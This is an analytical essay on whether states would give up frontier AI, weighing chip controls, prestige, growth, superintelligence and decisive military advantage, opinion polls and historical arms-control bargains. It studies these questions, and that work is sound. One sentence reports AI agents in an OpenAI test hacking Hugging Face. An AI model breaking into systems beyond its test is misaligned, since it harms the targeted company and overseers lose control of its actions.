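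Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, provides the best indication of what the rule could do. It expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed. At that speed, a laboratory that started seven months behind would be about thirteen months behind after a year.

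That estimate is a worst case for one company, and the rule is too new to have shown any effect. Moonshot might find other chips or make better use of those it has. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, chip controls could preserve an American lead more effectively than faster research at home. Such controls widen the gap only by slowing the other side, so they are about as close to a purely positional gain as AI policy offers. Under mutual renunciation, the United States would need them less, though it might still want to limit how quickly China could restart.

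A supplier with this kind of control may not turn it into influence. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes how members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are building their own security capabilities, partly to deny any one supplier such leverage. The leverage is plausible. The European and Chinese cases show states withholding technology, but neither yet shows a state obtaining a concession by threatening to withhold it.

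### Prestige

States have paid large sums for achievements whose main return was admiration. Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) argues that states engage in what the economist Thorstein Veblen called conspicuous consumption, buying expensive things partly to show that they can afford them. Gilady examines aircraft carriers, peacekeeping and large scientific projects, and argues that some navies buy carriers when cheaper ships would serve their needs better. On this view, part of a carrier's value comes from its cost, because it brings prestige only if some navies cannot afford one.

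*Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (2018), by Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon, compares the American Apollo programme with the treasure fleets that China's Ming dynasty sent across the Indian Ocean in the fifteenth century. In both cases, a leading power spent heavily on a project from which it expected little military or economic return. Musgrave and Nexon argue that it did so because its leaders worried that others might stop accepting its place at the top.

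Spending on Apollo gives a rough idea of how much prestige can be worth. The United States spent about $25 billion on the programme over more than a decade, which was well under half a per cent of national income a year. Some of the money bought science and engineering skills, so it spent less on prestige alone. The lead may have been worth more to the government than it paid. But the United States was also responding to Soviet successes in space, and would probably have spent much less without them.

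If rival states all gave up frontier AI, none would gain the prestige of being first, but they might not save all the money. By Musgrave and Nexon's argument, a government worried about its standing would probably look for another contest.

Prestige in AI also depends on which achievements people admire. Turbov observes that Washington measures leadership by computing power, company valuations and the test scores of frontier models, while Beijing looks at how widely public services and industries use AI. Both governments can therefore believe they are winning. This reduces the prestige at stake in a halt to frontier development, especially for China, which could still claim success by its own measure.

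### Growth as a source of power

Over longer periods, states have gained power mainly by outgrowing their rivals. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country pulls ahead by using a general-purpose technology widely across its economy, which depends heavily on how many ordinary engineers and technicians it trains. He disputes the assumption of many historians and strategists that a country pulls ahead by inventing a major technology and dominating the new industries around it.

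Ding's cases include two countries that led in new industries without becoming the leading economy. Germany was ahead in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading industrial power, helped by the spread of machine tools through many industries. In the 1980s Japan took large shares of the semiconductor and consumer electronics markets, but it did not overtake the United States, where businesses of all kinds used computers more.

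If the same holds for AI, being first to build a frontier model adds little to a state's long-run power, provided that rivals can soon use something similar. The leader would then lose less than it fears from a treaty against frontier development. States could still compete to put existing AI to use, which would matter more, so China's emphasis on deployment would be sensible with or without a treaty.

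Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, describes the opposing possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In the past, growth rates in leading economies changed slowly. If AI made growth accelerate, as some economic models predict, the first country to reach this stage would move further ahead even if its rivals later followed exactly the same path.

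The size of that effect depends on how fast economies grow. Finke estimates that American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If two otherwise equal economies followed the same growth path with that gap between them, the leader would be about 1.5 per cent larger at today's growth of around 2.5 per cent a year. At 18 per cent a year, the highest growth estimate in the previous section, it would be about 10 per cent larger. For the leader to be twice as large as its rival, both economies would have to double every seven months, or more than triple each year.

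Few economists expect anything like that, but the calculation leaves out ways a leader could lengthen its head start, such as controls on chips, and ways a follower could shorten it, such as copying or spying. Ding's history is therefore good evidence about technologies that people had to learn to use and that spread over decades, but weaker evidence about a technology that might do the learning itself.

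Even a huge economic lead might not bring as much power as it once did. Fearon argues that growth from AI, however large, would not enable a state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Such growth would matter far more to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

### Could superintelligence bring a decisive advantage?

This evidence would matter little if the first state to build superintelligence could disarm every other state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how some analysts think this could happen. An AI that improved itself might advance so fast that a small lead became overwhelming before rivals could react. It might then find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that its owner could destroy them, or design a missile defence that stopped every missile. The owner would no longer have to fear retaliation. Other analysts cited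 in the paper expect spies to steal any such advance so soon that the advantage would be short-lived.

Fearon gives the fullest case against a decisive advantage, which he applies to superintelligence as well as to lesser systems. A disarming strike has to find and destroy almost every weapon at nearly the same moment. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all 100 only 37 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each launcher, at least one would still survive about 10 per cent of the time. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation, so even an excellent AI would struggle to estimate its chance of success.

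The defender also has many cheap countermeasures. It can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, move submarines into lakes that enemy ships cannot reach, or hide weapons in space. Against a perfect missile defence, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it feared American progress on such defences. Fearon can imagine an AI defeating all these measures only if it could control people's minds, which he thinks would raise problems far larger than nuclear strategy.

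Fearon's argument is strong against the claim that a lead in AI would bring military dominance almost automatically, but it is less secure on timing. Decoys and new submarines take time to build, and a defender that learned of the danger late might not finish them in time. The attacker would also need time to build sensors, missiles or interceptors, and that work is hard to hide. A decisive advantage would therefore require AI to speed up the attacker's production much more than the defender's. Fearon is unsure about one shorter route, in which an AI disables an enemy's military communications while blocking every cyberattack in return. That might greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while.

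The value a government places on leading in AI depends heavily on how likely it thinks a rival's lead is to become a decisive advantage. Suppose it counts falling permanently under a rival's control as a loss of 100, and all the other effects of being behind as a loss of 5. If it gives decisive advantage a 1 per cent chance, the expected loss from a rival's lead is about 6. If it gives a 20 per cent chance, the expected loss is about 25. Records of nuclear crises, chip controls and Moon landings help estimate the other effects of being behind, but offer almost no help in estimating the probability of decisive advantage.

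In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller argues that the fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first even if such a strike were technically impossible. AI makes such a misjudgement easier because rivals cannot count its capabilities as they count missiles. A race could therefore lead to a war that leaves both sides worse off, even if neither had gained a usable lead.

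Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances instead of relying on being first for its security. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter weapons that use AI. If this worked, a rival would gain less from being ahead, whether or not the two countries ever agreed to stop. Each country could also keep its absolute gains, though the shared risk would remain.

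## Experiments, surveys and official statements on how much relative advantage matters

Wars and crises provide evidence about what a state can do with a lead, but not about how much people would want a lead that brought them nothing else. Researchers can study this by asking people to choose between outcomes that specify what each side receives. Polls and official statements are less controlled, but they are about AI itself.

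### More, or more than others

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two imaginary societies. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while everyone else earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while everyone else earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both, so they could buy twice as much in the second. About half of the 257 students, faculty and staff surveyed at the Harvard School of Public Health chose the lower income. In Grieco's formula, that choice implies a k above 0.4.

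How much respondents cared about having more than others depended on the good. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that quotes their findings, lists physical attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional goods and vacation time as the least. In a 2005 follow-up, health and safety were among the least positional. People also cared more about their rank in good things, such as restaurant meals and playgrounds, than in bad ones, such as potholes and unpleasant dental work. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others*, repeated the surveys in France and got mostly similar results.

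These answers support treating medical benefits from AI as mainly absolute gains. But people chose relative position over absolute amount more often for public goods than for private ones, so they may care more about rank when they think about their country than when they think about their own household.

The choices were hypothetical, and some respondents may have had practical reasons for preferring rank. Although the question held prices constant, a person might still expect richer neighbours to outbid them for a house near a good school. That person would want a high rank for what it could buy, much as the states in Powell's model want a lead for what it lets them take or protect.

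### Trade with a partner who also gains

Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, applied the question to international politics. In one experiment, students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, considered a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. The other country was Russia, China, Japan or Canada, chosen at random for each person. Yeung and Quek (2022) report in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* that respondents were more likely to support the agreement if the partner was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan.

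The description of the gains was the same each time, so the difference came from who would gain more. Yeung and Quek object that the experiment therefore tested the effect of the partner's identity, not the size of the gap. They also describe a study by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro that varied both. Its American respondents favoured trade restrictions most when the United States would fall behind a partner that was both rich and an enemy.

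Rousseau also found that some people preferred equal outcomes to an advantage, and that some compared themselves with others when they stood to gain but looked only at their own result when they stood to lose. This fits Solnick and Hemenway's finding that people care less about how they rank against others in bad things than in good ones. If governments behave the same way, they should worry less about a rival's share when an agreement prevents a catastrophe than when it divides profits.

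Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, used a larger and more representative sample. They surveyed 3,170 Americans in October 2013 and gave 2,350 of them a description of a trade policy in December. In one version the United States gained jobs and its partner lost jobs, in another both gained, and in the last the United States lost jobs and its partner gained. Average support in the two versions where the United States gained was 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale, so whether the partner gained or lost made no detectable difference in those versions.

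The average combined opposite reactions. Mutz and Kim had earlier measured how far each person favoured hierarchy over equality between groups. Those above the median preferred the policy that hurt the partner, while those below it preferred both countries to gain. About half the sample had said before the experiment that trade helps one country and hurts the other, and they also preferred the partner to lose.

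Only 22 per cent of respondents supported a policy that would cost one American job and create 1,000 jobs abroad. This doesn't show that people wanted to be ahead of other countries, because someone who gave foreign jobs no weight would also oppose the policy. In a later study by Mutz and Lee, Americans were again about equally supportive whether the partner country gained or lost, but Canadians preferred both countries to gain, according to Political Science Now's *How much is one American worth*.

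Yeung and Quek offer another reason for the flat American average. In their experiment, run during the US-China trade war, people wanted to gain more than their partner when both sides gained. When the partner lost, concern for its losses offset the appeal of a larger lead, even if the partner was China. Mutz and Kim's design could not separate these motives, because a partner's loss both widens the American lead and harms the other country.

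Yeung and Quek found that respondents cared about rank when both sides gained. A race to build frontier AI is closer to that case, provided that it does not end in disaster, while export controls meant to slow China are closer to the other case. The experiment suggests that the public might be less keen to hold a rival back than to get ahead of it, though respondents may be more willing to hurt a rival when they think their security is at stake.

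Mutz and Kim also found that respondents thought the United States gained more when its partner lost jobs, although the American gain was the same either way. Asking people how much their country would benefit from AI may therefore not measure absolute gains alone, since their answers could already include a comparison with China.

### People who pay to exclude others

In *Jealousy of Trade*, Imas, Madarász and Sarsons (2025) looked for people who value having what others want but cannot get. Participants bid for a print made for the study, knowing that one, two or three other people might lose the chance to buy it. The researchers classified participants as valuing exclusion if they bid more when three others might miss out than when only one might.

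They then asked 1,500 Americans about a 15 per cent tariff that would raise prices at home. People who valued exclusion were 12 percentage points more likely than others to support it. In a second version, where the foreign country found another buyer and lost nothing, the difference fell to about 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Fear could also lead people to support a tariff that weakens a rival. But Imas and colleagues found that results did not differ significantly between tariffs on China, Mexico and Canada, and presumably few Americans feared an attack from Canada. Their study is therefore some of the best evidence that some Americans want to exclude others even when doing so raises their own costs and makes them no safer. Political loyalties explain some of the pattern, since the 12-point difference fell to about 8 points after the researchers controlled for whether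 respondents were Democrats.

A second survey asked whether trade policy should keep American living standards well above China's even if goods became more expensive. People who valued exclusion were 11 points more likely to agree, but with only 201 respondents the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −4 to 26 points. The same people were about 15 points more likely to agree that the United States should come out on top in trade, a statistically significant difference.

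All of these studies compare outcomes by their difference, but people may also think in ratios. *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics* (Mulford and Berejikian, 2002) reports two prisoner's dilemma experiments in which the ratios between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the absolute differences did. Suppose one state gains 25 from AI and its rival gains 60, or 2.4 times as much. If a new medicine then brings each of them another 100, the gap is still 35, but the rival has gained only 1.28 times as much. A government that thinks in ratios would mind the same lead less when both states' absolute gains were large.

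### Leaders and simulated races

None of those respondents had to decide anything for a state. *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) gives experimental evidence on political and military leaders. Fear of losing status made people more likely to keep putting money into a failing investment, though having power partly protected them from this effect. A leader afraid of losing rank in AI might similarly continue a race after the expected benefits no longer justified it. But the experiment did not measure how much a leader would give up to stay ahead.

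Simulation games come closer to the choices governments face. In Intelligence Rising, players act as the United States, China and AI companies, all trying to develop AI that would radically transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, and often also required states with opposing ideologies to agree to leave one another's autonomy and values intact.

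Over time, the facilitators became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, particularly if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Such an agreement would achieve part of what mutual renunciation would, by reducing the advantage over rivals that a state gets from coming first, without requiring anyone to give up medicines or growth. But the winner could break the agreement, and the loser might by then have no way to enforce it.

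The players often lacked that kind of trust. Deception was common even after they agreed to slow down and focus on safety, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most frequent events in the games. Companies usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, for instance by nationalising them or forming a partnership. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. A losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

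The games are better at revealing possible problems than at estimating how likely they are. The findings come from what three senior facilitators recalled when an independent expert questioned them, not from comparing games with and without a particular treaty. The game was also designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Every team was trying to build transformative AI, so the game is a poor guide to whether states would agree to go without it.

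### American opinion on AI and China

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that eight in ten American adults think their government should give priority to keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 per cent thought development was too fast, 27 per cent about right, and 8 per cent too slow. Most people rated economic growth as highly important, about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

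On this measure, Americans ranked avoiding shared risk first, then absolute gains, and gains over rivals last. But respondents could rate every goal as highly important, so they didn't have to choose between them. Some may also want to compete with China because they believe doing so would keep AI safe or make the country richer.

Polls that ask people to weigh caution on AI against staying ahead of rival countries have had mixed results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead. But according to *China Fears Drive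 Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63 per cent of respondents to a September Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk.

The Fox News wording probably made caution easier to choose, since a country can be careful without falling behind. Support for restraint appears weaker when the possible loss of position is clearer in the question, though the polls also differ in date and sample. In all three polls, Americans faced a choice in which the United States might slow down while China continued, so the results are evidence about giving up a lead unilaterally. Someone who opposed that could still favour mutual renunciation, because China would have to stop too.

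Americans also disagree about how important it is to lead in AI and whether their country does. In June the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22 per cent thought it not too important or not important at all. In the same survey, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent said the United States, 18 per cent said the two were equal and 33 per cent were unsure (*More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI*, 2026). Finke's estimate, by contrast, puts American models ahead.

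Voters' views of a permanent halt or a temporary pause may depend on which country they think is ahead, because a halt would end that country's lead and a pause would preserve it. To learn how much public resistance to such agreements comes from wanting to lead, pollsters would need to ask about both kinds and about which country respondents think is ahead.

### What governments and companies put at stake

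Official statements on AI often combine all three kinds of stakes. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 promises new industries and scientific discoveries, but its central aim is to win a race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) notes that the plan describes a presidential vision of "global AI dominance". The administration also called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance.

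Chinese policy has competitive aims as well. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council called the technology a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025, days after Washington published its plan, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that emphasised cooperation on safety and sharing benefits with developing countries. China has a practical reason to use cooperative language, because a country seeking foreign customers and partners gains little by talking about dominance.

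| Statement | Stakes it emphasises | Main category |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Action Plan, 2025 | Dominance, new industries and science | Positional and absolute gains |
| Chinese national AI plan, 2017 | World leadership and economic development | Positional and absolute gains |
| Chinese governance plan, 2025 | Wider access and safety | Absolute gains and shared risk |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Cures, authoritarian power and AI that speeds up its own development | All three |
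| Trump, September 2026 | Chinese advantage if America slows down | Positional gain |
| António Guterres, UN secretary-general, September 2026 | Pacing AI and banning killer robots | Shared risk |
| Declaration by 22 countries, September 2026 | Human control and access to benefits | Shared risk and absolute gains |
| Burnham, November 2026 | Human control | Shared risk |

Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September 2026. Amodei proposed action within companies, between companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including with China. Wagman, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), considers worldwide action the hardest, because neither the U.S. nor China will hold back unless it is confident that the other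 is doing the same.

Wagman suggests that the two governments agree in advance to slow or stop specified work if certain warning signs appear, such as AI doing much more of its own research. They would not have to share values or agree on who should lead, since neither benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. The deal would address the shared risk and leave much of the competition in place. Wagman also accepts that it is fair to ask whether leading companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. A pause that preserved their lead would serve both their safety aims and their competitive interests, so their statements alone cannot show which matters more to them.

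The subject reached the UN General Assembly later that month. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, writes that a UN-backed scientific panel described current safeguards as "unravelling" after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. These measures could reduce shared risk without anyone giving up a lead.

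Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI. He wants governments to halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself, and argues that controllable AI could still cure diseases. If he is right, states would lose much less in absolute gains by halting only that work than by giving up all frontier development. But some developers expect self-improving AI to produce the largest medical and scientific advances.

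Trump's objection to slowing down is that China would gain an advantage. Taken at face value, this is an objection to stopping unilaterally, and a verified agreement covering both countries would largely answer it. The Action Plan's goal of dominance is different, because a state that wants to dominate would have to give up that goal in order to stop, even if its rival stopped too.

American diplomacy in the same month was less uncompromising than the speeches. Seth and Quaggin reported in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* that Trump had confirmed in July that AI would be on the agenda for his meeting with President Xi. By mid-September, concern about catastrophic risk had moved AI to the top of that agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments then agreed to hold their Super Intelligence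 Dialogue. A president can reject a UN scheme before one audience and discuss a narrower bargain with a rival before another, so neither position reveals the least he would accept.

Actions that require some sacrifice are usually better evidence of a government's priorities than speeches. American chip controls put some sales at risk to slow a rival, which suggests the government places real value on a lead. Britain's spending on AI testing and defences fits Burnham's emphasis on risk. But that spending would make sense whether or not other countries agreed to restrain themselves, so it does not show what Britain would give up in a treaty.

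The countries that speak most about human control and access also tend to have little chance of leading. The United States would give up a lead by supporting strict limits, but Finland and Kenya have none to give up. Their positions may differ more because of what each expects to lose than because of how much each cares about rank. A better test would be whether a government with a real chance of overtaking the leaders still supported a halt.

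## Past bargains in which states gave up a weapon or limited it

Rivals have sometimes agreed to stop competing over a weapon, and weaker states have sometimes given one up for fuel, money or promises. Neither happens often. *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is less than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Governments probably signed the bargains in which they gave up the least, so these bargains may make a deal over frontier AI look easier than it would be.

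### Battleships

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships that they could hardly afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the total weight of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new ships of either type for ten years.

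No state paid another to sign the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Each signatory gave up the chance to outbuild the others and no longer had to fear being outbuilt. Battleships have almost no civilian use, so the signatories did not need compensation for lost absolute gains. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, though demobilisation explains part of the fall. Japan had even more reason to want to spend less, because its navy had been taking nearly a third of the national budget.

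The ratio stopped the race in battleships but kept the navies in the same order of strength. Japanese naval planners wanted 70 per cent of American strength, which they considered the minimum for defeating a fleet that had just crossed the Pacific, but they got 60. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because the United States could build much faster, so a race would probably have left Japan with less than 60. The United States and Britain also promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan some of the security that extra ships would have. American codebreakers contributed to the outcome too, because they were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60.

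Competition then moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited their number and allowed Japan nearly 70 per cent of American strength in smaller ships. Hardliners in the Japanese navy still regarded an inferior ratio as a humiliation. In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits, the United States and Britain refused, and Japan gave notice to end the Washington treaty, which expired in December 1936. Finke notes that several members had broken its terms or its spirit by then, but still considers it a relative success.

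The hardliners wanted equal rank, which money could not have given them. Japan also wanted a larger fleet to help protect further conquests, having seized Manchuria in 1931. Leaving the treaty did not bring equality. In 1941 Japanese planners expected their navy to fall to about half of American strength by 1943 and to 30 per cent by 1944.

### Civilian nuclear technology

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers and commits all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV confirms their right to nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The five also promised, in vaguer terms, to negotiate towards disarmament.

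Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states the absolute gains from a nuclear programme, such as electricity and medical isotopes, but nothing in place of a bomb's value against an enemy. If the enemy joins the treaty too, each loses much of its reason to want a bomb, but the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises keep their advantage over both.

The same help can also make a bomb easier to build. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a military threat. He argues that civilian projects provide trained engineers and materials, which make a bomb easier to build if the government later feels threatened. India's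 first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not joined the NPT, however, so this case is better evidence about the effects of assistance than about Article IV.

Other researchers doubt that the link is so strong. A country that already wants a bomb may seek civilian help as cover, in which case its ambition explains both the help and the weapons programme. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. It suggested that these programmes attract outside scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

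In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) uses case studies to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the NPT, which gave them more to lose if they later decided to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Gibbons could both be right. If the help raised a country's chance of seeking a bomb by 2 percentage points, and the NPT membership it secured lowered that chance by 3, the offer would have been worth making. In the model in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* (Spaniel 2022), donors also learn from a joint project how skilled the recipient is, and so how much else they need to offer it.

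The treaty has about 190 members and is still in force. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Scholars disagree about how much the treaty contributed to this. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out the sceptics' view that states join because they have little intention of building a bomb, so the treaty shows which states are already willing to forgo one but does not restrain the others. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that statistical studies have produced varying results and have not settled the matter. American military protection is another explanation for the restraint of countries such as West Germany and Japan.

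### North Korea's reactors

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then reversed the decision before the withdrawal took effect. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and it was building two larger ones. In June 1994 the United States considered bombing Yongbyon.

Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze all three reactors and its plant for extracting plutonium, and admitted inspectors to monitor the freeze. In return, an international consortium would build North Korea two reactors less suited to making bombs, and the United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

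The oil and the new reactors were officially meant to replace the electricity that North Korea was giving up. The new reactors would have produced about 2,000 megawatts, nearly eight times the 255 or so that North Korea's own three reactors would have produced. The extra capacity looks like compensation for the programme's bargaining value. The deal also promised steps towards normal diplomatic relations and an American assurance against nuclear attack. Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes North Korea's plutonium programme as part of a coercive campaign to change American behaviour.

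The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. Oil shipments were often late, the new reactors fell years behind schedule, and control of Congress changed within weeks of the signing, leaving it hostile to the deal. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly working to enrich uranium. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Since neither side fully kept its promises, the case cannot show whether prompt deliveries would have preserved the freeze.

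### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the third largest arsenal in the world, when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In January 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations and cancel some of its energy debts, and the United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in 1996.

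The fuel compensated Ukraine for the commercial value of the uranium in its warheads. The security assurances replaced deterrence, but they did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

The nuclear arsenal Ukraine gave up may have been worth less than the number of warheads suggests. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to take control of the weapons and maintain them. Western governments also made clear that they would give little aid to a nuclear Ukraine. Nobody can be sure whether Ukraine could have built a working deterrent before Russia acted to stop it.

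### Buying out a weapon in advance

William Spaniel, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, became interested in such deals in 2009, when he saw President Obama urge Iran to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear programme. He set out to prove that such a deal could never work, because a strong state has no reason to keep making concessions to a weak one. He recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb* that the mathematics showed he was wrong.

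An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two states divide the revenue from a disputed gas field, which is worth 100 a year. One gets 30 at its present strength but could get 50 with nuclear weapons. The weapons would cost 45 to build, and both states value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's.

Spread over later years, the cost of building comes to 5 a year. The state therefore does no better by building than by accepting a steady 45, and its rival can offer 45 from the start. The rival keeps 55, compared with the 50 it would have once the other state was armed. The state gets 15 of the extra 20 that the weapons would have brought, without building them. In symbols, it accepts a yearly offer of at least

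*w* − *k*(1 − δ)/δ

where *w* is its yearly share if armed, *k* is the cost of building, and δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's.

No court has to enforce the deal. The state would gain nothing by taking the 45 and building anyway, because it would spend 45 to raise its income by only 5 a year. If the rival went back to offering 30, the state would start building. Both sides benefit from the money saved on weapons.

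The rival does not always need to offer concessions to keep a state from building weapons. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, finds that a state will not build if the weapons are too expensive or if its rival would attack to stop it. In the example, an extra 20 a year would not repay a building cost above 180. The rival would attack if it expected 58 a year from an immediate war, after counting the damage, because it would get only 50 a year once the state was armed. In either case, the state would not build and would keep receiving 30 a year.

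A state can benefit if weapons become harder for it to build. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) argues that when weapons are too cheap, a state that could build them gains so much bargaining power that its rival loses interest in making concessions and may prefer to attack.

In the model, a rival can persuade a state to forgo a weapon by conceding what the weapon would have won, provided the issue is one that states can divide, such as revenue, trade terms or territory. The model also implies that if nuclear threats work as rarely as Sechser and Fuhrmann found, small concessions should be enough to secure restraint. But states cannot divide first place, and concessions are a poor substitute for security, because a state that discovers a broken promise only when it is invaded may have no time to arm.

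Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, reports that more than five times as many states could have built nuclear weapons as have done so, and attributes the difference to agreements. That seems to give agreements too much credit, since many of those states had powerful allies or no enemy that would justify the expense. Duck of Minerva finds Spaniel's model persuasive but does not treat such deals as the main reason so few states have the bomb.

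### When the payments can stop

In Spaniel's model (*Bargaining Over the Bomb*, 2016), deals last because the state that accepts them can still build nuclear weapons. Spaniel shows that a state that expects to lose this ability has reason to build them at once, because its rival will stop making concessions when the threat disappears.

Suppose the state in the example could build this year but never again. The rival might pay 45 this year, but would pay only 30 a year after that. The deal would then be worth a total of 315 to the state, and building would be worth 450, so the state would build. A reliable promise of slightly more than 45 a year would have left both sides better off.

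| Bargain | Continuing benefit to the state that held back | Could it start again? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (Japan) | Rivals' restraint in ships and bases | Yes, it kept its shipyards | Japan left to seek equal rank |
| NPT | Civilian technology and other members' restraint | Often | Still in force |
| Agreed Framework | Fuel oil | Yes, at Yongbyon within months | Payments stopped and North Korea resumed |
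| Ukraine | Security assurances | Only slowly and at great cost | Russia invaded |

Ukraine comes closest to the danger that Spaniel describes. It handed over the weapons, used up the fuel it received in return, and was left with a promise that Russia could break. Under Spaniel's model, Ukraine should have held out for more unless it expected little from the arsenal. That is plausible given the cost of taking control of the warheads, and a high cost would also explain why Ukraine accepted a modest payment.

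North Korea fits the model in one respect, since it resumed plutonium production soon after the oil stopped. But the simplest version of the model assumes that a rival can see a state building weapons. North Korea enriched uranium in secret while it received the oil, so it did not have to choose between the oil and a weapons programme. The naval treaty fits the model least well, because it was a mutual limit among strong states and the dispute that ended it was partly about rank.

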